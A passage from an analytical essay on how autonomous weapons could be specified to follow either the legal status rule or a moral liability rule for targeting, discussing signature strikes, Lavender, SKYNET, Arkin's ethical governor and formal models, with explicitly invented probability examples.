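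| F | Nearly removes the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times higher for the other million | 11 |
| G | Removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it endangers a minority to benefit everyone else. Policy G also treats people unequally, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think robots could be like policy G, because they would remove the risk to the soldiers they replace and, if they were accurate enough, also reduce the risk to enemy civilians.

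They therefore set two conditions. The machines must endanger non-combatants less than an all-human force would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technologically feasible. They think some weapons could meet both, such as machines that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery crossing a border. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since robots might, for example, make governments readier to go to war. They favour regulating the machines over banning them.

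Simpson and Müller use the legal distinction between combatants and non-combatants for simplicity, and say that readers can substitute another account of liability. Substituting the liability rule makes a great difference, because the people whom the machine must not endanger then include soldiers defending their country. An invader's robots would meet the first condition only if they killed fewer of those soldiers than human troops would, which is the opposite of what the invader wants. The defenders' robots would have to endanger the invader's non-liable conscripts less than human troops do, even though human troops can take prisoners.

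Sparrow rejects the comparison with human armies. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, the fact that other soldiers usually kill three is no defence. He also doubts that civilians' preferences can justify using robots. Civilians may well prefer robots to badly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns, but only because an army is going to threaten them with one or the other.

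This second objection is strong against an aggressor, which cannot claim credit for sending something slightly safer than a human army that should not be there at all. It is weaker against a state that is defending itself and has to fight with something. That state's civilian victims can still reasonably ask it to use the means that endanger them least.

### Which humans should machines be compared with?

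Heller complains that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions, when real soldiers are tired, biased and afraid. He expects machines to become better than humans at following the law, and he thinks they should be judged by whether they follow it at least as well as humans do.

Eggert argues that the hardships of battle explain why the law tolerates wrongful killing by soldiers. Heller misreads her when he counts her among the critics who believe that only a being that can suffer may ethically kill. He replies to these critics that soldiers in a firefight rarely reflect on what they are doing, and that one drone pilot described remote combat as "like a video game". The human failings he describes support Eggert's case, because if machines can avoid most of them, there is less reason to judge machines by a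 rule that makes allowances for them. Heller also judges machines by how well they follow the law, a standard Eggert disputes because a machine that follows the law better than any soldier could still kill people who are not liable.

In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, thinks that comparing humans with machines is misleading because they increasingly choose targets together. Engineers build their own assumptions into the software, for instance that someone who regularly changes phones is more likely to be a fighter. The software then shapes what officers decide. Bo cites a +972 Magazine report on Israel's Lavender system, in which one source said he normally spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

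She also points out that nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers attack the wrong people. Militaries keep this information secret, and states have not agreed on how much error is acceptable in a machine. Without a human error rate, no one can tell whether a weapon meets Simpson and Müller's first condition.

Heller and Bo also disagree about accountability. If a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, he commits no crime, so Heller thinks innocent mistakes by machines would create no new gap in accountability. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. Armies often call something a mistake when it results from a series of failures by programmers, analysts and commanders, and she thinks criminal law should adapt so that courts can trace responsibility through the whole system.

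Her account of joint targeting raises another problem for a separate law for machines. The officer who approved Lavender's targets was not under fire or defending his life, so most of the reasons for tolerating mistakes by soldiers did not apply to him. Yet a law that covered only fully autonomous weapons would leave him under the looser rules for humans. An army could avoid the stricter law by adding a person to approve targets. To prevent this, the stricter law would have to cover software that recommends people as targets.

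### May people program what they may not do?

Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that rules for machines can sometimes be looser than rules for people, although the points above might suggest that they should be at least as strict. Francis and Karhu reject the principle that people should program a machine to do whatever a human ought to do in the same circumstances.

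The first argument is that others can know in advance how a machine will behave, and may change their own behaviour as a result. Suppose a country announces that its border guns will fire on any invading soldier, including conscripts who are not liable to be killed. If the announcement deters the invasion, the guns kill no one. A human guard cannot use deterrence to justify shooting a conscript once it has failed. But an aggressor could make similar threats to stop its victims from resisting, so the argument helps only if the threat serves a just purpose.

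The second argument is that programmers do not know who will be harmed and who will benefit. A rule may be justifiable to everyone beforehand because it lowers each person's risk, even though a human carrying it out would face a particular victim. This argument gives some support to equal rules for machines if states agree on them in peacetime, before anyone knows who will attack whom. It gives much less support to an invader that updates its targeting software during the war, because its programmers then know whose soldiers the machine will kill and which side will benefit.

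## Could a machine find out who is liable?

In a war between regular armies, a machine can often apply the status rule by recognising a uniform. To apply the liability rule, it would have to determine at least five things about a person: whether his side has a just cause, how much he contributes to the threat, what he knew or could have found out, whether anyone forced him, and whether the attackers have a less harmful way to stop him.

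| What the judgement needs | What might show it | What would usually stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Justice of the cause | Court rulings, UN votes, public evidence of who attacked first | Secret intelligence and the government's real aims |
| Contribution | Video of his actions, unit records, intercepted orders | Whether his work makes any difference to the fighting |
| Knowledge | Rank, private messages, access to independent news | What he believes, and whether he could have learned better |
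| Duress | Conscription laws, punishments for desertion, messages about threats | Whether he would have served anyway |
| Alternatives | Positions of nearby troops, images showing whether he is armed | Whether he would surrender if someone asked him |

Sensors are best at recording outward conduct, such as a man laying a mine, and cannot record his reasons. Rosen, in *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare*, a 2022 Oxford thesis, gives the example of a civilian who enters a building or drives along a route that terrorists use. The civilian may not know that they use it, and they may have stopped using it. Rosen doubts that even long drone surveillance can reveal whether a civilian means to contribute to an unjust threat.

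Records have a different weakness because they mostly describe groups. A law that punishes desertion with death gives every conscript a possible excuse, but it doesn't show which of them would have volunteered.

Intercepted messages may be the best evidence about an individual, and language models could read them in bulk. A conscript might tell his mother that his officers threatened to shoot him. But once the enemy learns that such messages protect soldiers, officers can order everyone to send them.

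Criminal courts routinely judge knowledge and duress, but they take months and hear from the accused, whereas a man asleep in barracks has no chance to give his side before a drone attacks. Rosen quotes Henry Shue's view that nobody can judge the moral responsibility of strangers quickly and accurately even in peacetime, and that trying to do so in battle is "worse than pointless". She replies that juries convict people without being certain, and that armies can now watch people for longer and collect more information about them.

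### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a classifier, software that sorts people into categories, combines all the available evidence and flags anyone it rates as liable. It flags 90% of the people who are liable and 20% of those who are not. The defenders run it on the invader's soldiers, 60% of whom are liable, and on the invader's civilians, 1% of whom are liable. All these figures are invented.

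| | Soldiers | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Liable | 600 | 100 |
| Liable and flagged | 540 | 90 |
| Not liable but flagged | 80 | 1,980 |
| Share of flagged people who are liable | 87% | 4% |

The soldiers' result also follows from a calculation with odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a soldier is liable are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A flag is 4.5 times as likely for a liable soldier as for one who is not liable (90% divided by 20%). This figure is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying 1.5 by 4.5 gives odds of 6.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.87, that a flagged soldier is liable.

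McMahan suggested, as an example, that a confidence level of about 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, might justify soldiers in shooting. To reach that level from odds of 1.5 to 1, the defenders need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12.7. The classifier could provide it if it still flagged 90% of liable soldiers but wrongly flagged only about 7% of the others.

A second test as good as the first would also be enough, because 4.5 times 4.5 is about 20. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Two programs that read the same phone records will probably be wrong about the same people.

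The same classifier is almost useless for civilians, because innocent civilians so outnumber liable ones that about 96% of those it flags are not liable. For a flagged civilian to have a 0.95 probability of being liable, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900, which means it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent civilian in 2,000. An army that tested its software on captured soldiers could therefore get terrible results when it used the same software on a city.

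Nobody knows the real base rate, the share of people in a group who are liable. It depends partly on how much responsibility liability requires, which philosophers dispute. If only 30% of the soldiers were liable, the probability that a flagged soldier was liable would be about 0.66.

The classifier looks more useful for deciding when to hold fire. If the defenders attacked all 1,000 soldiers, as the status rule allows, they would kill 400 who were not liable. If they attacked only the soldiers the classifier flagged, they would kill 80 who were not liable and spare 60 who were. So software that falls short of 0.95 could still prevent many wrongful deaths if the army used it only to remove people from a list of lawful targets.

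### Signature strikes and phone records

Governments have already tried targeting people individually on a large scale. The American and Israeli programmes described below assessed whether a person seemed to belong to an armed group or pose a threat, but none assessed whether the person was morally liable.

After 2001 the United States used drones to kill suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere. According to Heller's *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the vast majority of these attacks were signature strikes, which target groups of men who show characteristics "associated with terrorist activity" but whose identities the attackers do not know. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were mid-level or senior figures.

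Rosen lists some of the signs that the US military accepts as evidence of membership in an armed group, such as using the group's safehouses, travelling along its secret routes and travelling with its members in remote places. She thinks such standards can lead to disasters like the one in 2012 at Zowi Sidgi, in an area of Pakistan that Taliban fighters often travelled through. Two drone strikes there reportedly killed 18 mining and farm labourers, some of whom had come to rescue survivors of the first strike.

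Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report, citing several officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence later proved him innocent. A government that counts this way cannot learn its error rate, because it records nearly every man it kills as a correct target.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find terrorists in phone data with a program called SKYNET. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes leaked slides showing that the agency used the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. Some tests had an error rate of 0.18%, which could mean about 99,000 mislabelled people. At 0.008%, the best rate the NSA claimed, the program would still mislabel 4,400. It apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's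 bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report.

It is unclear whether anyone died because of these errors. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* says outsiders don't know what the agency did with the results, and the government does not seem to have treated every match as a threat. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that a Guardian writer disputed the press accounts of the program. SKYNET is therefore better evidence about base rates than about wrongful strikes.

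### "Near certainty" in the 2013 guidance

In May 2013 the Obama administration tightened its rules for strikes outside war zones, which it called "areas of active hostilities". The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance, allowed the killing of a known individual only if his activities posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Except in extraordinary circumstances, officials needed near certainty that the person was the lawful target, that he was at the location, and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants.

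They also had to find that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. They could not propose a killing as a punishment. The agency that nominated a target had to prepare a profile that noted gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and officials had to review approved names every year.

Parts of this look like a liability test, since officials had to consider what the person was doing and whether something milder would stop him. But the published criteria did not require them to consider whether anyone had forced him or what he believed about his cause. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) found that the document does not explain what kind of intelligence officials need to decide that someone may be killed. The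 document also gives no figure for near certainty.

The guidance also left the definition of a non-combatant to the law of armed conflict, so its protection for non-combatants did not cover anyone whom government lawyers considered a member of an enemy group. A separate section covered targets other than known individuals, including vehicle bombs, and Rosen thinks that American policy did not rule out signature strikes.

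Some estimates put civilian deaths from drone strikes outside active war zones at zero in Obama's final year. Rosen contrasts these with a later New York Times investigation that found a pattern of civilian harm under both Obama and Trump, with strike teams classifying civilians as combatants on flimsy intelligence. The investigation was not limited to strikes under the guidance, so it does not show that the rules failed. But such misclassification makes a low official count of civilian deaths weak evidence that the rules worked.

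The White House's *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes* (2017) replaced these rules. Rosen reports that officials then applied the near certainty standard only to women and children, and a lower standard of reasonable certainty to civilian men.

### Lavender

The fullest public account of an army scoring a whole population is a report by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the report, which relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army trained a system called Lavender on photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to recognise characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives. The training data also included some civil defence workers. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point as many as 37,000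 people were on its list of potential targets.

The officers said they knew the system was only about 90% accurate but spent only seconds on each name. They also said the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. According to a copy of the original article in the AI Incident Database, Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

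If 10% of the people on the list, about 3,700, were there by mistake, the other 33,300 would be members of armed groups, but the score would not show how many of them were liable. If 60% of members were liable, to reuse the invented figure, only 54% of the people on the list would be.

The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF (2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives. Under its rules, an analyst must identify each target independently and may not rely on the database alone, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe such tools as a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior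 intelligence officers examine the recommendations.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military describes its procedures and the officers describe what they did under pressure early in the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. The two accounts hardly differ on liability. The IDF's rules define a human target as a member of an organised armed group or someone who directly participates in hostilities, which is the status rule.

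### Rosen's case for limits based on liability

Rosen, who finished her thesis before the reports about Lavender, thinks the American strikes went wrong because their rules were too loose. She wants US officials to judge people more individually. Outside war zones, she would ban strikes based on group membership unless they were needed to stop an imminent attack. Officials would need evidence that the particular person was actively planning, supporting or conducting unjust attacks. Without that evidence, they would have to presume the person was a civilian.

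Rosen would keep the phrase "near certainty" but extend it, so that officials would need near certainty that the person was liable and present, and that the strike would spare civilians and anyone they might mistake for a combatant. Reasonable certainty would be enough if an attack was imminent and would do serious harm. She defines near certainty by the work officials must do. They must search all the available intelligence and collect more where it conflicts or lacks detail, ideally from several kinds of source. In the worked example, a second, independent test would provide this additional evidence.

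In one of Rosen's examples, an anonymous caller tells a London police officer that some men have booby-trapped a block of flats and will blow it up if anyone comes near. Rosen thinks the officer should not have a sniper shoot the men on that information alone, even though time is short, because the caller might be a former business partner with a grudge. The officer should at least find out who lives there and whether they have criminal records.

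Rosen accepts that her approach would be slow and expensive, since following one person may take several drones and many analysts. She replies that a country with America's military budget can afford it. Critics also worry that terrorists would exploit stricter rules by hiding among civilians. She answers that looser rules have strategic disadvantages too, because every innocent death helps terrorists recruit.

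Rosen's case is persuasive for the operations she has in mind, in which a government may watch a few suspects for weeks or months. It is harder to apply to a war against an army of conscripts, where the defenders may have minutes to decide about thousands of people. She also leaves two of the hardest questions open. She doesn't set an exact threshold for liability, and she assumes for the sake of argument that the United States had a just cause against groups that posed a continuing threat.

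### Does individual scoring widen the war?

Rosen wants individual judgement to shorten the list of targets, but it could also make the list longer. One of the sources on Lavender said, "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy." An army can find liable people among civilians only by collecting information about everyone, including their jobs, friends and opinions. Once the army has a score for everyone, it can get more targets by lowering the cut-off.

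Targeting individuals may also loosen the geographical limits on war, because a person can be followed anywhere. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes how the practice has spread from counterterrorism to relations between states, as in the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. In its war with Russia, Ukraine has used American intelligence to target particular senior officers.

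Past mistakes can carry over into new software. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* warns that a system trained on the American drone campaigns could learn to treat men of military age in certain towns as targets. It also cites US Central Command's claim that American forces, with help from AI, struck more than a thousand targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. An officer who spent twenty seconds on each target could approve a thousand in less than six hours, while an analyst who spent a day looking into each person's beliefs and circumstances would need almost three years.

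These dangers are much smaller when an army uses scores only to spare people who are already lawful targets, because a biased score then exposes no civilian to attack. The army would still have a reason to collect private information, but it could collect it only on enemy forces. The practical risk is that a government builds the system to spare conscripts and later uses the data for something else.

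### Who tells the machine which side is just?

Evidence about an individual soldier can never make up for doubt about whose cause is just. Suppose the defenders' machine assigns a probability of 0.90 to its own side being in the right. Because almost no enemy soldiers are liable if its side is in the wrong, this doubt lowers the probability that a flagged soldier is liable from 0.87 to about 0.78. Even perfect information about him could not raise it above 0.90. An error about the cause would also make nearly every killing wrongful, rather than only the killing of one misjudged soldier.

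McMahan's proposed international court could determine who is liable, but it does not exist. Rosen suggests that soldiers can already learn a good deal from the United Nations. In March 2022, 141 of its 193 member states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. She compares such a vote to a jury's verdict and says that soldiers ought then to know that their war is unjust and lay down their arms. A machine could take account of the same vote.

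The comparison with a jury is generous to governments, because jurors hear evidence and should have no stake in the result, while governments have allies and trade to protect. The vote on Ukraine came after the invasion had begun, and the facts are less clear in many other wars. The answer may also change during a war, since a state that began fighting for a just cause can later have a duty to stop.

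Even a perfect court would have to get its ruling into a machine that belongs to one of the parties. Engineers could design the machine to accept only a signed message from the court, but the owner could block the message or replace the software. An aggressor would have a strong reason to do this, because a machine that accepted the ruling would not fight for the aggressor. The ruling would mostly restrain governments already willing to obey it.

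Rosen also proposes a treaty that avoids the problem. States and armed groups would agree that both sides may kill people only if they are individually responsible for posing a threat, just or unjust. In a supreme emergency, a party could go back to killing by status if it publicly explained why. A machine that followed this rule would not need to determine who was in the right, and it might spare the army cook. But the volunteer defending his country has chosen to threaten the invaders, so their machine could still shoot him, which is the killing that revisionists most want to rule out.

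## How would each view be written as a specification?

Engineers cannot build or test a targeting machine until someone specifies exactly when it may attack and what it does when it cannot determine whether it may. The status rule is easier to write than the liability rule because the treaty articles are already almost a list of conditions.

### The status rule as a checklist

Under the status rule, the machine may attack a person only if all six conditions in the table are true. If any condition is false or unknown, the machine holds fire.

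| Condition | What a machine can observe | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a combatant or a civilian directly participating in hostilities | Uniform, insignia, a weapon in use | Whether an act is an integral part of an operation |
| The person is not *hors de combat*, a medic or a chaplain | Raised hands, a white flag, a red cross | Whether a wounded man can still fight |
| The weapon can hit this target without striking at random | Guidance accuracy, blast radius | Whether that is accurate enough for this street |
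| Expected civilian harm is not excessive | People and buildings nearby | "Excessive", and the value of the military advantage |
| The attackers have taken all feasible precautions | Warnings sent, other weapons available | "Feasible" |
| Nothing important has changed since someone approved the attack | New arrivals, a recall signal | Which changes matter |

Even the observable signs can be misread. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes software that would help a submarine crew identify ships. In its example, the software cannot classify a fishing boat as civilian or military, and a heat map shows that it mistook a harpoon for a sign that the boat was military. The software warns the crew and leaves the decision to them.

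The terms that need judgement have no agreed numerical meaning, so whoever writes the specification must supply one or leave the judgement to a person. New technology also makes some of these terms harder to apply. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the causation test for direct participation fails when a civilian hacker only configures a group of AI agents, which then attack on their own.

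Holding fire whenever anything is unknown is stricter than the treaty, which requires attackers to give a person the benefit of the doubt only about whether that person is a civilian. This rule also requires engineers to decide how the software handles missing information. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, turn written duties into formal rules for language models that do military staff work, such as planning medical evacuations. Their monitor can return "not sure", but it treats a statement about something with no recorded location as false. A targeting system should not copy that convention, because if the camera could not see a man's hands, the system would treat "he is surrendering" as false and might fire.

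Requiring every condition also reduces overall confidence. If the machine assigns a 95% probability to the attack passing each of the six conditions, and its errors are independent, the probability that the attack passes them all is only about 74%. For an overall probability of 95%, each condition would need a probability above 99%.

### From Arkin's governor to formal models of the law

Engineers have tried to check attacks against written conditions since at least the late 2000s, when Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype with US Army funding. They named it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It stores prohibitions from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its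 troops may use force. It also stores any obligations to attack that the rules of engagement contain.

The weapon fires only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so legal permission alone is not enough. The governor also looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm, and it blocks the attack if even that harm is too great relative to the target's importance. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The team assumed that sensors could distinguish soldiers from civilians and report a level of certainty.

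Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the governor the most advanced prototype of a "maximally just" weapon, one that reasons about everything it may ethically do. They consider this a distant goal and think such complex reasoning could introduce fatal errors. They instead propose a "minimally just" weapon. Humans choose the target as they do now, and the weapon blocks the attack only if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender. For example, a missile might abort its strike after recognising a red cross on a roof.

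This design needs much less interpretation, and engineers could add it to existing weapons. But of the five people in the earlier example, it would recognise only the surrendering officer. The missile engineer wears no emblem, so his safety would depend entirely on the humans who choose the targets.

Galliott and Scholz expect some enemies to paint false red crosses on military sites, but reply that this is already a war crime and that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The weapon also reacts only to symbols the targeting staff did not already know about, so a false emblem they had identified would not stop it. Galliott and Scholz are less worried about markings that fool software but not people. One team made a classifier read every altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, but another team's system, which first had to find the sign in the image, recognised the altered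 signs every time.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, return to the more ambitious approach and write the legal tests as formulas. Their system generates possible attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, and predicts the military advantage and civilian harm of the rest. An attack must then pass five tests:

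1. No other attack offers the same advantage with less civilian harm.
2. The harm is not excessive.
3. The attack has the best available ratio of advantage to harm.
4. It achieves the commander's goals.
5. It breaks no weapons treaty.

If no attack passes the tests, the machine does not attack. If several pass, it ranks them by military advantage. A commander can also keep some of the tests and delegate others to the machine. An earlier paper from the group, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presents a formal model with an experimental check.

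One of the formulas' two problems is in the test for excessive harm. As printed, the test passes an attack if its advantage is no greater than a constant times a score for civilian welfare. That score rises as harm falls, so an attack could fail because it offers too much advantage. This is probably a slip, because the prose describes the test correctly.

The second problem comes from combining the tests. Suppose attack A gains 4 units of advantage for 1 unit of harm, attack B gains 9 for 3, and the commander needs at least 6. A has the better ratio, but only B meets the goal. The system would report that no lawful attack can achieve the goal, although B might be lawful. Engineers could fix this by comparing ratios only among attacks that meet the goal.

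Zurek and colleagues assume that software can already distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. They consider scoring advantage and harm the hardest remaining step, and suggest using either explicit formulas or examples that people have labelled. Either way, someone has to decide how much a farmer's death counts against the capture of a bridge. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, is more doubtful that machines can follow the laws of war, because the rules are of different kinds, their meaning varies, and applying them requires "global reasoning".

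### Law-following AI

Modern language models can read the law without a programmer translating it into code. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that this undermines the older assumption that engineers must hard-code a small, fixed set of legal rules. It proposes that AI agents, especially in government, should obey a broad range of laws and refuse illegal orders.

They leave open how an agent should act when the law is unclear. If it relied on its own interpretation, it could reach radical conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignored improper influences such as its chance of bribing the judge. But many legal questions about what governments may do never reach a court, probably including most questions about whether civilian harm is excessive.

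Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that O'Keefe and colleagues do not say whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may defeat a rule's purpose while satisfying its wording, for example by warning civilians ten seconds before a strike. One that follows the spirit has to work out what the rule is for, which brings back the moral disagreements the law was supposed to settle. This is a good objection to treating the status rule as purely technical, since words like "feasible" make little sense without the rule's purpose.

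A law-following agent would refuse to attack the missile engineer, but the law gives it no reason to spare the volunteer defender. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Seth Lazar, describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" that other approaches can supplement in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). They also distinguish formal guarantees from specifications that hold only with some probability. A developer might be able to guarantee that a drone's software will never release a weapon outside a set area, but could give only a probability that the person below is a soldier.

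Some written rules of engagement are already stricter than the law. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules for a language model that helps run a checkpoint. They forbid lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent and de-escalation has been attempted, and they require the system to keep monitoring if intent is ambiguous. Operators cannot override them. Applied to the five people, these rules would spare the cook and the sleeping conscript, although both are lawful targets. They would not spare the volunteer, because he intends to shoot the invaders.

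### The liability rule as a threshold

The liability rule also needs several conditions. A machine may intentionally kill a person only if:

1. given the evidence, the probability that he is liable is at least some threshold;
2. killing him would help to stop the threat, and nothing milder would do, such as waiting or capturing him;
3. his death is not out of proportion to the harm it would prevent, given how responsible he is.

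If any of these is false or unknown, the machine holds fire. Wide proportionality then limits how much harm it may do to anyone nearby who is not liable, including soldiers. This version leaves out the lesser-evil justification because it might let a machine justify killing almost anyone.

Setting the threshold requires a moral judgement about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. If killing someone who is not liable is 19 times as bad as sparing someone who is, the machine should fire only if the probability of liability is at least 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If it is four times as bad, 0.8 is enough. Sparing a gunner who is taking aim is usually a worse mistake than sparing a man asleep in barracks, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit both cases.

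The threshold is also of little use until someone decides how much responsibility makes a person liable. Under the high bar, anyone who passes the probability test is probably responsible enough that narrow proportionality makes little difference. Under the low bar, many people who are only slightly responsible pass, so narrow proportionality has to limit the harm done to them, and nobody has proposed a number for it.

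### Doubt about the cause

If only unjust combatants can be liable, the probability that a soldier is liable has two parts:

P(liable) = P(his side's cause is unjust) × P(liable, if his side's cause is unjust)

The second part can never be more than 1, so a soldier's probability of liability can't exceed the probability that his side's cause is unjust, as in the previous section. If the machine puts that probability at 0.7, no evidence about a soldier can raise his probability of liability above 0.7, and a soldier flagged by the invented classifier would reach only about 0.61. Only more evidence about the cause itself, such as a captured invasion plan, could raise the limit, and it would do so for every enemy soldier at once.

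With a threshold of 0.95, the defenders' machine would hold fire against the whole invading army. If exactly one side is just and the invader's machine has the same evidence, its limit for the defenders is 0.3, so it would hold fire too. Any threshold above 0.5 would let at most one of the two machines attack, which is what a revisionist wants when the evidence about the war is good. When the evidence is poor, a high threshold stops both machines, which benefits an invader whose troops already occupy the country.

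This result has two exceptions. If neither side has a just cause, both limits can be high. A machine on either side could still stop just combatants from committing a massacre.

In practice, each government would probably enter 1 as the probability that its own cause is just, which would remove the limit. A designer cannot prevent this by building weapons only for just wars. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), the philosopher John Forge points out that the Soviet T-34 tank fought the German invasion, and tanks of the same design later helped to suppress the East German uprising of 1953. He concludes that nobody should design weapons. A less drastic conclusion is that the probability of a just cause has to be a setting that can be updated, so the specification must state who may change it.

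### Four ways to join the rules

A designer could use either rule alone or require an attack to pass both (the combined rule). A fourth option is to use the status rule to determine whom the machine may attack, and liability only to choose among lawful targets or to prefer capture. The table applies these options to the five people, again assuming that the machine has all the facts, and that killing a liable person would help to stop the invasion when nothing less harmful would.

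| Person | Whose AI decides? | Status alone | Liability alone | Combined rule | Status, with liability for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping conscript | Defenders' | Attack | Attack under the low bar, spare under the high bar | Same as liability alone | Attack after more responsible soldiers, or capture |
| Army cook | Defenders' | Attack | Attack under the low bar, probably spare under the high bar | Same as liability alone | Attack after more responsible soldiers, or capture |
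| Missile engineer | Defenders' | Spare | Attack | Spare | Spare |
| Volunteer defender | Invader's | Attack | Spare | Spare | Attack |
| Surrendering officer | Either | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |

*"Attack" means that the rule permits an attack.*

Only the combined rule spares both the engineer and the volunteer. It also limits the damage if the invader's government lies to its machine about the cause, because the machine could still attack only people whom the law already lets the invader attack.

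Ranking changes much less. Zurek and colleagues rank lawful attacks by military advantage, and a designer could use liability to break ties. If attacking either of two barracks would bring the same military advantage and endanger civilians equally, the machine would attack the one that houses volunteers before the one that houses conscripts, without losing any military advantage. A designer could also let the machine accept slightly less advantage to kill fewer people who are not liable, but someone would have to decide how much advantage to give up.

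An army with enough ammunition would eventually attack everyone on the list, so ranking them might only delay the conscript's death. Ranking also doesn't protect the volunteer, because almost none of the defenders are liable and the invader's machine has no soldiers more responsible than the volunteer to attack first.

### Does the combined rule always stay within the law?

Adding a liability test to the status rule seems legally safe, because the combined rule permits no attack that the status rule forbids, and the law does not require any attack. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use the absence of a duty to attack to argue against autonomous weapons. They argue that even a machine that followed the law better than soldiers do would lack the human capacity to show more restraint than the law demands. The combined rule partly answers them, because programmers can build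 in some of this restraint beforehand, though not mercy for situations they did not imagine.

The argument for legal safety works only if designers leave the rest of the legal test unchanged. In the earlier example, a strike on an ammunition depot would kill four civilian munitions workers and two children, and all six deaths count under the law. A designer who thinks the workers are liable might remove them from the count, and the machine could then approve a strike that the law forbids. The combined rule therefore has to apply the legal test for civilian harm in full and add any deaths of non-liable soldiers separately.

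The liability test can also increase the danger to civilians. Suppose the defenders could gain a similar advantage by bombing a remote barracks full of conscripts or a headquarters in a city. The test rules out the barracks, so the machine attacks the headquarters, although Article 57 favours the barracks because fewer civilians are at risk there. The army could have bombed the barracks and refused only because of its own rule, so the attack on the headquarters is arguably unlawful. A safer design would first find the target that the law favours, then apply the liability test to it, and hold fire if the target fails.

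With these two corrections, the combined rule complies with the targeting articles. A state might still have to change its own military orders, because a commander lawfully ordered to destroy the barracks may not be free to let a machine refuse.

### What the combined rule costs

The most obvious drawback is lost military effect. In the previous section's invented example, defenders who attacked only the flagged soldiers would spare 380 of their 1,000 lawful targets, including 320 who were not liable. If they also required a 0.95 probability of liability, they could not attack anyone, because the probability was only 0.87 even for flagged soldiers.

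The 380 soldiers could go on to kill defenders, who are not liable either. If they killed more than 320, an average of about 0.84 each, the rule would lead to more non-liable deaths than it prevented. This comparison counts a death the machine fails to prevent the same as one it causes, which many philosophers would reject. But it gives even a revisionist some reason to lower the threshold for a country fighting off an invasion.

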